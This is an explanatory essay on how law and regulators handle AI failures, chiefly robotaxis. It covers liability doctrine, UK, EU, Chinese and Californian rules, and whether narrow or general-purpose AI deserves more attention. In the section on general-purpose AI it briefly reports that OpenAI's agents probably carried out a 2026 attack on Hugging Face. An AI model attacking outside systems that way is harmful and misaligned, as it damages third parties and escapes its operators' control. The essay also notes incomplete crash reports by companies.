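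A company's share of the fault for a crash does not measure how badly it behaved. Someone who knowingly takes a serious risk can still bear only a third of the responsibility for the result. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the group objects to punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver, McGee, mainly responsible. The court should instead consider whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to punish, whatever McGee's share of the fault.

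### Proving that learned software is defective

Injured people in the United States can sue a company for negligence or under product-liability law. Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of that harm. Suppose a camera that monitors drivers costs $100 for each of 200,000 cars, or $20 million in all, and would prevent four deaths, each valued at $10 million. The expected harm of $40 million is twice the cost, so leaving out the camera would be negligent. Juries rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, but they weigh similar things.

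In a product-liability case, the plaintiff tries to show that the product was defective. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a badly soldered sensor in one car. A fault in software that every car shares is usually a design defect. Florida courts use two tests for design defects, according to the Chamber's brief. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The second requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

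An alternative design is easy to describe when the fault is in a hand-written rule, such as the one-second pause that Uber could have removed. It is much harder to describe when a neural network fails to recognize a person. The plaintiff's expert would have to show that other training data would have fixed the error without causing worse ones, which could require the company's data, its simulator and a lot of money. The company can estimate *P* from millions of miles of driving, while the injured person has data from only one crash. A later software update may not help the plaintiff either, because US courts generally do not accept a repair as proof that the earlier product was defective. The courts want companies to make repairs without fear that the repairs will be used against them.

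The *Benavides* plaintiffs largely avoided this problem because a jury can decide whether Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on a country road without understanding a neural network. Plaintiffs will have fewer such arguments in robotaxi cases, because a robotaxi has no driver to monitor or mislead.

### Holding the software to a driver's duty

In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman proposed giving a "computer driver" the same duty of care as a human driver and making the manufacturer liable when the computer driver breaches it. A jury would consider whether a human who drove the same way would have been negligent, so the plaintiff would not have to find the fault in the software.

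This would make some cases easy. A human driver who hit a pedestrian and then drove off with her under the car would be negligent, as would one who passed a school bus while children were getting off. The Santa Monica case would be harder, because the jury would have to decide how slowly a careful driver would have passed the school.

Software's lack of a mind isn't a serious obstacle to judging it careless, because courts already judge drivers mainly by what they do, not by what they were thinking. A robotaxi company would have to pay for strange mistakes even if its cars were much safer overall, but human drivers also have to pay for a bad mistake after twenty years without one. A company with Waymo's low rate of insurance claims could afford to be judged by the same rule.

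A human standard can also be too low. A human driver might be excused for failing to see a pedestrian on a dark road, but a car with lidar should detect her easily. A product-liability claim would still be useful in such a case.

The proposal is least helpful for fleet stoppages, because each waiting car may be behaving much like a cautious human driver. A legal claim over the company's staffing and planning would suit these cases better. Even then, a patient whose ambulance came late would have to prove that an earlier arrival would have made a difference and that the robotaxi, not the blackout, caused the delay.

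### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines could leave nobody to blame. On this view, people are responsible for a machine's actions only if they can predict and control them. A machine that learns may follow rules that its makers did not write and cannot foresee. Blaming the makers would then be unfair, and the machine itself cannot be responsible.

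The crashes in the court records do not fit this account well. Uber's engineers programmed the one-second pause, and its managers decided to put one person in the car instead of two. Tesla had a record of McGee's strikeouts. Robotaxi companies also decide when to release a new version of a network, so they keep some control that they would lose with the learning machines Matthias describes, which change as they operate. Even if a company cannot predict every mistake, it can decide how much testing to do and where to let the cars drive.

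The responsibility gap may be real for some failures, such as a network that fails to detect a person in an unusual wheelchair after thorough testing, but a court can still make the company pay without finding anyone morally at fault. Criminal law leaves a bigger gap because prosecutors usually need to prove individual guilt. In Tempe, though, that gap came from the number of people involved, a problem also common in large organizations that don't use neural networks.

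In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Uber's operator only partly fits Elish's idea, which concerns people with limited control, because an attentive operator could probably have avoided this crash or made it less severe. She deserved some of the blame, but she received nearly all of the punishment. She was the only person convicted, although Uber had designed her job and supervised it poorly.

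In *Benavides*, Tesla also blamed the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* concludes that this strategy may no longer convince juries. One verdict under appeal is weak evidence for that, but it shows that a civil jury can divide the blame, which the criminal case in Arizona did not do.

The danger Elish describes remains when a car has no driver. If a child had been hurt when a Waymo passed the school bus in Austin, the remote worker who gave the wrong answer would have been the person most directly involved. Whether that worker deserved the blame would depend on how clear the camera image was, how much time the worker had and how many other cars were waiting, all of which Waymo controls.

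### Deciding in advance: the British and European laws

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before a crash happens. Each self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. The person in the seat is immune from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is on, but must still take over after a proper request and remains responsible for things like insurance. If nobody aboard has the job of taking over, a licensed operator must oversee the trip. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates victims first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

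Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter standard than the average driver. It also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if the offense is linked to a death or serious injury. Cruise's incomplete reports might have led to charges under such a law.

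However, the protection for the person in the seat covers only vehicles that the government has authorized as self-driving. Safety drivers in unauthorized test cars and customers using driver assistance would still be legally responsible, so it would not have protected Uber's operator or McGee. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested most of it.

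The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) mainly concerns compensation. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care, and it can be liable for a defect introduced by its own update or for failing to supply a necessary safety update. These rules cover defects like the school-bus fault, which came from an update.

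The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and, if the company refuses, presume that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person has shown that a defect is likely. The second presumption helps when experts cannot determine how a neural network produced its output, though courts in different countries may interpret "excessively difficult" differently.

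In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensation under Florida's rules on shared fault. Under the directive, a third party's contribution does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, so a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the full amount and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. On the Florida jury's figures, the manufacturer would owe $129 million instead of $42.6 million, although European courts usually award much less for pain and suffering, and the directive provides no punitive damages.

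Manufacturers can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a country has excluded this defense. The defense is especially relevant to learned software. For example, a company might argue that no known test would have revealed how its network would treat an unusual wheelchair. That argument would be much weaker if the company had never tested its cars with wheelchairs.

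## What regulators can require and stop

A court can make a company pay after its car hurts somebody, but it seldom decides whether the company's other cars may drive the next day. Regulators can decide that. They can approve a system before it carries passengers, demand reports while it is in use, and take a fleet off the road. Governments use these powers in very different combinations:

| | Approval before use | Reporting during use | Stopping a fleet |
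|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | None for driving ability | Crashes and safety defects | Recalls, usually with the company's agreement |
| California | Permits, after test miles and a safety case | Crashes, mileage, stranded cars, police notices | Immediate limits or suspension |
| China | Permits, plus a national standard from July 2027 | A standard for incident data is in preparation | Suspended services and frozen permits |
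| European Union | Vehicle type approval | Safety-relevant incidents | Restriction or withdrawal of an approved type |

### The United States: reports and recalls

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no agency has to approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, not how well software drives. Some of them assume a human driver, so a car without a steering wheel may need an exemption. The main exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2025 NHTSA opened another exemption program to vehicles built in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

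For nearly a decade, NHTSA has also encouraged companies to submit safety self-assessments. Another law firm's review, Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), notes that the assessments are voluntary, that NHTSA does not approve or comment on them, and that companies have tended to submit general descriptions of their products.

Federal oversight therefore relies heavily on companies' crash reports. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives a company five days to report a robotaxi crash in which someone dies or goes to the hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious robotaxi crashes, mostly those with more than $1,000 of damage, in monthly reports. They must also report a collision between two other vehicles if a robotaxi's steering or braking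 allegedly contributed to it. Fines for late or untruthful reports can reach $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 2025 version of the order relaxed several duties and gave companies four more days to report a fatal crash. They previously had one day, and they had to file at least one report every month, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) welcomed keeping the order but objected that the changes do little about companies that underreport crashes. Underreporting probably matters more than the four extra days. Cruise filed its first report one day after the San Francisco crash, but the report left out the dragging.

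A bigger gap is that the order covers only crashes, not traffic violations. It also runs for only three years from April 2025.

NHTSA stops dangerous vehicles mainly through recalls. It can order a recall, but it must first give the manufacturer a chance to respond, and stopping cars immediately generally requires the company's cooperation or a court order. In the school-bus case, NHTSA opened its investigation quickly, 25 days after the first known violation, but Waymo's cars kept driving past schools during the investigation.

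In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating how driverless cars perform, but the Senate did not pass it. A House bill introduced in early 2026 would raise the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles a year and require companies to prepare a safety case. In September 2025 NHTSA announced that it would adapt several vehicle standards to cars without manual controls. The changes would make these cars easier to approve for sale but would not require tests of how they drive.

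### California: permits and targeted limits

Until April 2026, California's motor-vehicle agency, the DMV, could only suspend or revoke a driverless permit, and it rarely did. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, lists only two companies whose permits the DMV had suspended or revoked, Cruise and Pony.ai, a Chinese developer whose test car hit a road divider in 2021. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV considered suspension too drastic and negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet, less than two months before the dragging crash.

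The rules of April 28, 2026 gave California's DMV intermediate restrictions it can impose. Under the *Order to Adopt*, it can limit a fleet's size, hours, area or types of road, or require a person in the car. It normally has to give 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately when it finds an "imminent hazard".

The DMV used this power in November to ban Waymo from freeways for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A company under such a limit can request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the limit stays in force in the meantime. Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to choose between ending more than a million rides a month and asking Waymo to stop voluntarily.

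The DMV can also immediately suspend any car under an open federal recall of its automated driving system, a much stronger power that has attracted little attention. Apparently all of Waymo's driverless cars were under such a recall in late November, so the rule would have allowed the DMV to remove them from city streets as well. That would have been a mistake, given Waymo's low injury rate there. The rule may also make companies more reluctant to admit defects, although federal law requires them to file recalls anyway.

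Companies must now test their vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before they can carry the public. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for an ordinary car. The company must also submit a safety case, which the DMV may show to outside experts. After that, the company needs new approval for seven kinds of change, including driving on a new type of road, driving in a new area, and raising the top speed by more than 15 mph. To add a type of road, it must update its safety case and test for another 25,000 miles.

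These distances are too short to reveal rare faults. If a fault causes trouble once in a million miles, the chance of seeing it in 25,000 miles is about 2.5%, and in 100,000 miles about 10%. Waymo drove roughly 560,000 miles a day in the second quarter of 2026, so its fleet would encounter the same fault about every two days. The mileage requirement can keep out a company whose cars are plainly not ready, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case for rarer faults.

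The seven changes do not include a new software release, so the update that made Waymo's cars drive around school buses would have needed no approval, even though it affected their behavior more than a change in operating hours would.

**Police notices.** Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to the company. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no fine. According to the Assembly's briefing, a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their license, and it is unclear what the DMV will do with the notices.

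The notices could still be useful, because each one entitles the DMV to ask for video, sensor data and a list of every similar incident. Such a list would fill much of the gap in Waymo's recall filings. From a single school-bus violation in California, the DMV could then learn of all the others in the company's logs.

The DMV used to learn about stranded self-driving cars from social media and the news. Companies must now report them every quarter and say whether a car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several cars stopped at once. But the definition covers only cars that somebody has to retrieve or drive away, so fewer than 64 of the 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco blackout would have counted. The DMV could fix this by also requiring companies to report every stop of more than two minutes in a traffic lane.

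In California, driverless car companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to order its fleet out, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains. This should work well around a fire but less well in a blackout, because cars leaving the area must still cross its dark intersections.

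A second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), decides whether a company may carry passengers commercially. CBS News reported that Waymo's planned San Diego service still needed the commission's approval after the DMV had approved a larger area for the company. A CPUC decision from August 2026 addressed Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for the areas the DMV had approved (CPUC, 2026).

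The division makes some sense, since driving well and looking after a stranded passenger are different skills. But a fleet stoppage doesn't fit clearly into either category, because it mainly endangers people outside the cars and results partly from how the company runs its service. After the blackout, Waymo gave its detailed figures to the CPUC, but the DMV has the power to limit how the cars drive.

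### China: a freeze and a new standard

China reportedly suspended new permits for driverless cars after the Wuhan stoppage. According to the Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, companies could not add robotaxis, start new test projects or enter new cities. Three national agencies, including the industry ministry, also told local governments to review their own programs. Services outside Wuhan continued, and Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide said theirs were running normally.

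The freeze lasted until July, when *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that permits had resumed. It applied to every company, although the failure had occurred at only one. That can be reasonable while nobody knows the cause, since other fleets might depend on a remote server in the same way. But Apollo Go still had not disclosed the cause in September, so outsiders cannot tell whether the authorities lifted the freeze because the company had fixed the fault. China had also frozen approvals for several months from late 2024, to calm taxi drivers and other Wuhan residents who feared for jobs. Officials can act quickly when they do not have to publish their reasons, but companies then cannot learn from a freeze what they must repair.

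The new national standard, GB 44721-2026, is much more specific. It takes effect on July 1, 2027 and covers cars, buses and trucks at Levels 3 and 4. The previous version, from 2024, was only a recommendation, according to the state newspaper Global Times (2026). A system must now be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, and must not create unreasonable risks for anyone on the road.

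According to the industry ministry's statement, inspectors will audit the manufacturer's arrangements for managing safety from design to daily use and examine its safety file for completeness and robustness. Independent testing bodies will then confirm the results on a track, on public roads and in simulation. Uber's self-driving group had no formal safety plan in 2018, so an audit of this kind would have been a serious obstacle for it.

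"Attentive" is a weaker word than "careful", which the British Act uses. The difference could matter in a case like Santa Monica, where the dispute is about the car's speed before the child appeared. The ban on unreasonable risk could require a car to be cautious before it detects a child, but inspectors will have to decide how much caution that means near a school.

The most important question for preventing a repeat of Wuhan is what a car must do when it loses its connection. The ministry's statement mentions requirements for when and how a car must perform a minimal risk maneuver, but neither the statement nor the Global Times article mentions lost communications. The draft would have required cars to find a safe place to stop on their own, but these accounts don't establish whether the final text requires this of a car that has lost only its network connection. Tests of single cars could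 also miss the problem, so the auditors would have to ask what happens when the company's servers fail.

Baidu's self-driving subsidiary, Huawei, BMW and Volkswagen were among the companies that helped draft the standard. Standards committees everywhere rely on industry experts because they know where the technology fails, but these experts also have an interest in requirements that their companies' products already meet.

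### Europe and the United Nations

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a vehicle. A national authority examines the design, and its approval is valid in every member state. EU rules from 2022 extended type approval to fully automated vehicles. They require tests, an audit of the company's safety management, and reports on safety-relevant incidents once the vehicles are in use. They also limited production to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. At that rate, Waymo would have needed about three years to put its current fleet on the road.

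Regulators can require approval of both the vehicle and the area where it operates. Germany, for example, requires both, along with a human technical supervisor who can switch the system off remotely.

Europe regulates software updates more directly than California does. Under a United Nations regulation that the EU applies, a manufacturer must assess whether an update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval and, if so, go back to the approval authority before releasing it. Waymo's school-bus release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, so it might well have been such an update. But the manufacturer makes the first assessment, and Waymo had not noticed the danger.

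The UN has written rules on automated driving since 2020, when it adopted a regulation for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. In June 2026 it approved a global regulation for automated driving systems in general, according to the Chinese ministry, which led the drafting. The 2026 regulation falls under an agreement that includes the United States and China. A country that votes for it must consider adopting it in national law but does not have to adopt it. The same UN working group prepared a parallel text for countries that use type approval.

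The EU's AI Act adds little for cars because it leaves them to existing vehicle laws, though the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. If a medical device needs an outside assessment under medical law, however, its AI generally counts as high-risk, and the maker must meet the Act's own requirements on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The EU postponed the Act's high-risk requirements in 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, and those for AI built into products now start on August 2, 2028. The delay therefore affects hospitals much more than robotaxis. The Commission has also proposed treating medical devices more like vehicles, which would leave more of the detail to medical law.

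### Which failures the rules would have caught

| Failure | Rule most likely to help | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's poor supervision of its test drivers, 2018 | Company audit (China, EU) | Auditors may see good documents and miss daily practice |
| Waymo's school-bus update, 2025 | Review of software updates (EU) | The company decides first whether an update matters |
| Later school-bus violations | Police notices (California) | An officer has to see the violation |
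| San Francisco blackout, 2025 | Safety case that covers remote assistance (California) | The reviewer has to think of the whole fleet |
| Wuhan stoppage, 2026 | Company audit and minimal-risk rules (China) | Tests of single cars would not show it |
| Cars in closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Immediate limits on road type (California) | These apply only after somebody notices |

No approval process in the table would reliably have prevented the freeway entries. Waymo's cars had driven tens of millions of miles without a driver before the company opened freeways to the public, far more than California's minimum. Reviewers might have asked for evidence about construction zones, and Waymo would probably have shown them simulations in which its cars behaved well.

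Powers to require reports and stop a service look more useful for regulating a company as experienced as Waymo. If regulators had required Waymo to report every entry into a closed lane within five days, they would have learned of the October incidents in October. Requiring approval before use is more valuable for newcomers. Cruise's high crash rate in San Francisco was visible in its first few hundred thousand miles. An agency that compared that rate with human drivers' before allowing a larger service would have had good reason to refuse.

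### National rules or local power

Companies want one national rule, since a car that recognizes stopped school buses in Phoenix should also recognize them in Atlanta, and fifty state safety reviews would mostly repeat each other. Covington notes that California's new reports overlap with NHTSA's, and that the state's design requirements, such as a light showing that the system is driving, may conflict with federal authority over vehicle design, in which case federal law would override them. A small state agency may also lack the experts to evaluate a neural network.

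Their second argument is that some faults appear only in use. The calculation about test miles supports this, and if the RAND argument for early deployment is right, a long approval process could also lead to more deaths. But finding faults in use is defensible only if the company reports them and somebody can stop the cars when a repair fails. A national law that removed California's power to stop the cars, without giving NHTSA an equivalent power, would weaken the argument for early deployment.

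Cities and schools often see a problem first but have no authority over it. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject an expansion of Waymo's service, citing 911 calls about driverless cars stopped in traffic. The commission approved round-the-clock service for Cruise that August, and within days Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews. In Austin the school district could only ask Waymo to stay away, and Texas law bars cities from regulating driverless cars. A power like California's to close an area would not have helped the district either, because it is meant for emergencies rather than routine school hours.

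Local power also has risks. A city might use a safety rule to protect taxi drivers' jobs, much as China froze permits in 2024 to calm protests. A robotaxi that has to obey different rules every few miles could also make more mistakes.

The best solution would be to divide the work between national and local government, because a national agency can better judge how well the software drives and local officials know where the school buses stop. Congress could let a city or school district impose a short, narrow limit after documented violations, for example two weeks around school hours. The national regulator would then have to confirm the limit or lift it. Under this system, Waymo would have lost some rush-hour trips in Austin and had a strong reason to fix the problem faster.

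Opposition in California shows how hard any settlement will be. Covington reports that the state's Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers, has vowed to take legal action against the new rules, and that state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

### Rules for remote staff

California has gone part of the way toward the emergency planning that Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman called for after the blackout. Its new rules require remote assistants to be trained, hold a driver's license, and be able to bring a car to a controlled stop. A foreign license is enough, so companies can keep them abroad.

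The state requires companies to answer firefighters and police within 30 seconds. The Assembly's briefing describes no time limit for answering requests from the cars themselves, which was the bottleneck in the blackout.

Requiring a minimum number of assistants per car would not ensure that cars get help promptly. In the hypothetical fleet described earlier, the same 20 assistants either kept up or fell far behind, depending on how often the cars asked for help. The requirement would also penalize a company that had made its cars more independent.

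Regulators could set a maximum time that a car may stand in a traffic lane waiting for an answer, and require each company to show in unannounced drills that its whole fleet can meet the limit. The company could meet it by hiring more people, running fewer cars or improving the software. One of the drills should cut the network connection entirely.

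## Do narrow systems matter as much as general ones in the near term?

An engineer who can audit a robotaxi company's safety case could instead test AI agents. Few people can do either job well, so regulators and research funders have to decide how to divide their attention between narrow and general-purpose AI over the next five years or so.

### The case for equal attention

Missy Cummings, who joined NHTSA as a senior safety adviser after accepting the job in late 2021, wrote in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023) that a chatbot's mistakes may produce nonsense, but "a self-driving car can kill you." By her count, at least 25 confirmed deaths in the United States had already been linked to automotive AI, including driver assistance. She considers the AI in cars and chatbots closely related because both use statistics to guess what comes next, whether a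 word or a steering input.

One of her examples is a Cruise robotaxi that drove into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Cruise explained that its model had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to predict where the rear of this one was, and had rejected lidar data that showed the true position. Any other car running that model could have made the same mistake behind an articulated bus.

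Cummings opposes a ban or even a pause. She wants permits, defined operating limits and regulators who understand the technology. She complains that both industry and people who claim machines can already outsmart humans have too much influence on the debate.

Epic's sepsis model, an example from medicine, also supports her case. But parts of her essay are out of date. She wrote that self-driving cars had about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions, but IIHS later found that other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones. Her contrast between language models, whose errors produce nonsense, and self-driving cars, whose errors can kill, was also stronger when language models mostly produced text.

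### The case for putting general-purpose AI first

More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which leaves out narrow AI. The report covers only general-purpose AI, and only its "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. It groups these into malicious use, malfunctions and the wider effects of mass adoption, such as lost jobs.

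Two of their findings help explain the concern. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may be ineffective and hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Regulators can learn from a robotaxi crash in time to prevent most later ones, but they may not have that opportunity with a pandemic.

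The report makes no policy recommendations and presents its limited scope as a complement to other work, so it doesn't claim that narrow systems matter less. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to arguing that general systems should take priority. It points out that a single model can enable cyberattacks, generate disinformation and speed up weapons development, so safeguards on that model could reduce many risks at once. By contrast, a safeguard on a robotaxi protects only people on the road.

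Harm from a robotaxi fleet also has a rough upper limit. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars killed someone on the same day, thousands of people would die. General-purpose AI has no comparable limit, and its failures are no longer confined to text. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company's agents probably carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

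### The case against the division

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They reject the idea that AI is like a new species. They argue that risk comes mainly from how people deploy AI, much less from progress in AI methods. In their view, what matters is a system's power to change the world, which even a very capable system may lack.

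Their proposed controls come largely from ordinary engineering. A system should have access only to what its task requires, fall back to a safe state when it malfunctions, and stop automatically when it crosses a set limit. These controls suggest three questions to ask about any system, narrow or general:

| System | What does it control? | How widely do people use it? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
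| Waymo's driving software | Cars on public roads | 4,488 cars in November 2026 | The company and regulators |
| Epic's sepsis model | Nothing directly; it alerts staff | Hundreds of hospitals | Each hospital |
| An online chatbot | Nothing directly; it answers users | Up to hundreds of millions of people | Its developer |
| A language model that anyone can download | Whatever its users connect it to | Nobody knows exactly | Nobody, once copies have spread |

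The chatbot and the downloadable model are both general-purpose, but the chatbot is more like the robotaxi in terms of who can stop it.

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as a case study in how markets and regulators reward safety. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the industry, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise closed after losing its license. They believe safety helped cause these outcomes. That is plausible for Cruise, but these three companies and Tesla are a small sample, and Waymo also had a very rich parent company.

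Their sepsis example is less convincing. They say AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous and cite the sepsis model's failure as a reason, but hospitals adopted that model quickly and discovered its weakness afterward.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede some large exceptions. Their essay leaves out military AI, and they accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, though they consider that concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on a personal blog, oliviahelens suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people, herself included, would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it isn't evidence against the essay's claims. The camps are not entirely separate, since Narayanan and Kapoor both contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues.

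### What incident databases count

Counts of recorded failures are a poor way to compare narrow and general AI, partly because they depend on how incidents are recorded. The two best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers to submit reports, and a monitor run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, which uses language models to sort news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the first and 9,218 in the second. Part of the gap comes from double counting. The OECD's software groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news months later can be counted as a new incident.

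A failure enters such a database only if somebody notices it, recognizes AI as the cause, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report. To use invented figures, if 70% of cases got through each of these five steps, about 17% would reach the database, compared with about 77% if 95% got through each step.

In Mengesha and colleagues' examples, a fatal driverless crash that is officially investigated is very likely to be recorded, while a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country is very unlikely to be. Both systems are narrow, so the databases are biased toward sudden, visible harm rather than simply toward one kind of AI.

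Harm from chatbots is often private. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. From OpenAI's published figures and user numbers, they estimated that about 2.4 million such conversations took place in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They applied error rates from deliberately difficult test conversations to all conversations on the subject, so these estimates may be too high. The estimates also count inadequate answers, not injuries. Even so, the database is clearly a poor measure of how common such conversations are.

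For driverless cars, they could use the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 537 | 1,021 |
| Estimated miles driven | 57 million | 187 million |
| Incidents per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |

The first row alone would make the technology look increasingly dangerous, while the last row suggests it is getting safer. But NHTSA relaxed its reporting rules during 2025, and the calculation doesn't adjust for that, so some of the improvement may only reflect reduced reporting. The mileage is also uncertain because it depends on Waymo's share of all driverless miles, for which Mengesha and colleagues averaged two estimates, 49% and 68%. Depending on which estimate is used, the 2025 rate could be anywhere from about 4.4 to 7.5.

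Public attention also distorts trends in reported incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that people report more incidents when AI is in the news and may report fewer once a system becomes routine. A robotaxi stuck at an intersection was news in 2023 but may soon seem too ordinary to report.

Counts by company don't separate narrow from general-purpose AI either. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. Alphabet owns both Waymo and Google, so its total mixes robotaxis with chatbots and search. According to the study, the databases also overrepresent large English-speaking companies.

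The databases are even less useful for finding causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools an agent used. The Tempe investigators had a record of every label that Uber's software gave the pedestrian. Outsiders would need similar records to explain why an agent failed.

### What experts expect

A catastrophe that has never happened leaves no incidents to count, so researchers ask experts to estimate its likelihood. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the group's anonymous answers and could revise their own. Each rated only the risks they knew about. If governments and companies carried on as before, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. Among the five most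 severe risks, they gave AI with dangerous capabilities the highest chance, 21.5%, which fell to 12% if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions.

"Catastrophe" here means either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so it covers very different events. At $10 million per life, a value US agencies often use, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the other threshold. An expert thinking of a huge cyberattack on banks and another thinking of a pandemic could both have answered 20%.

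Forecasting tournaments produced much lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a much worse event, one causing at least about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues accept that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

The survey had no question about whether narrow or general-purpose AI was more dangerous. Its weapons category includes autonomous weapons, which can be narrow systems. Overreliance and unsafe use, the category closest to the driver-assistance crashes, ranked 20th for severity but 8th when all the experts picked their top three concerns. Many of them apparently worry about common harms that they don't expect to be catastrophic.

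### An expected-harm comparison

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The following inputs are all assumptions, chosen to show how the comparison works:

- Narrow systems cause 200 deaths a year.
- General-purpose systems cause 50 deaths a year in ordinary use.
- General-purpose systems could also cause an extreme event that kills 1 million people. Its probability is *p* in the first year and doubles every year.

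Over *T* years, the expected deaths are

narrow = 200 × *T*

general-purpose = 50 × *T* + 1,000,000 × *p* × (2^*T* − 1)

The last bracket adds up the doubling, since 1 + 2 + 4 makes 7 over three years.

| Expected deaths | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| General-purpose, *p* = 1 in 1 million | 51 | 281 | 1,523 |
| General-purpose, *p* = 1 in 100,000 | 60 | 560 | 10,730 |
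| General-purpose, *p* = 1 in 10,000 | 150 | 3,350 | 102,800 |

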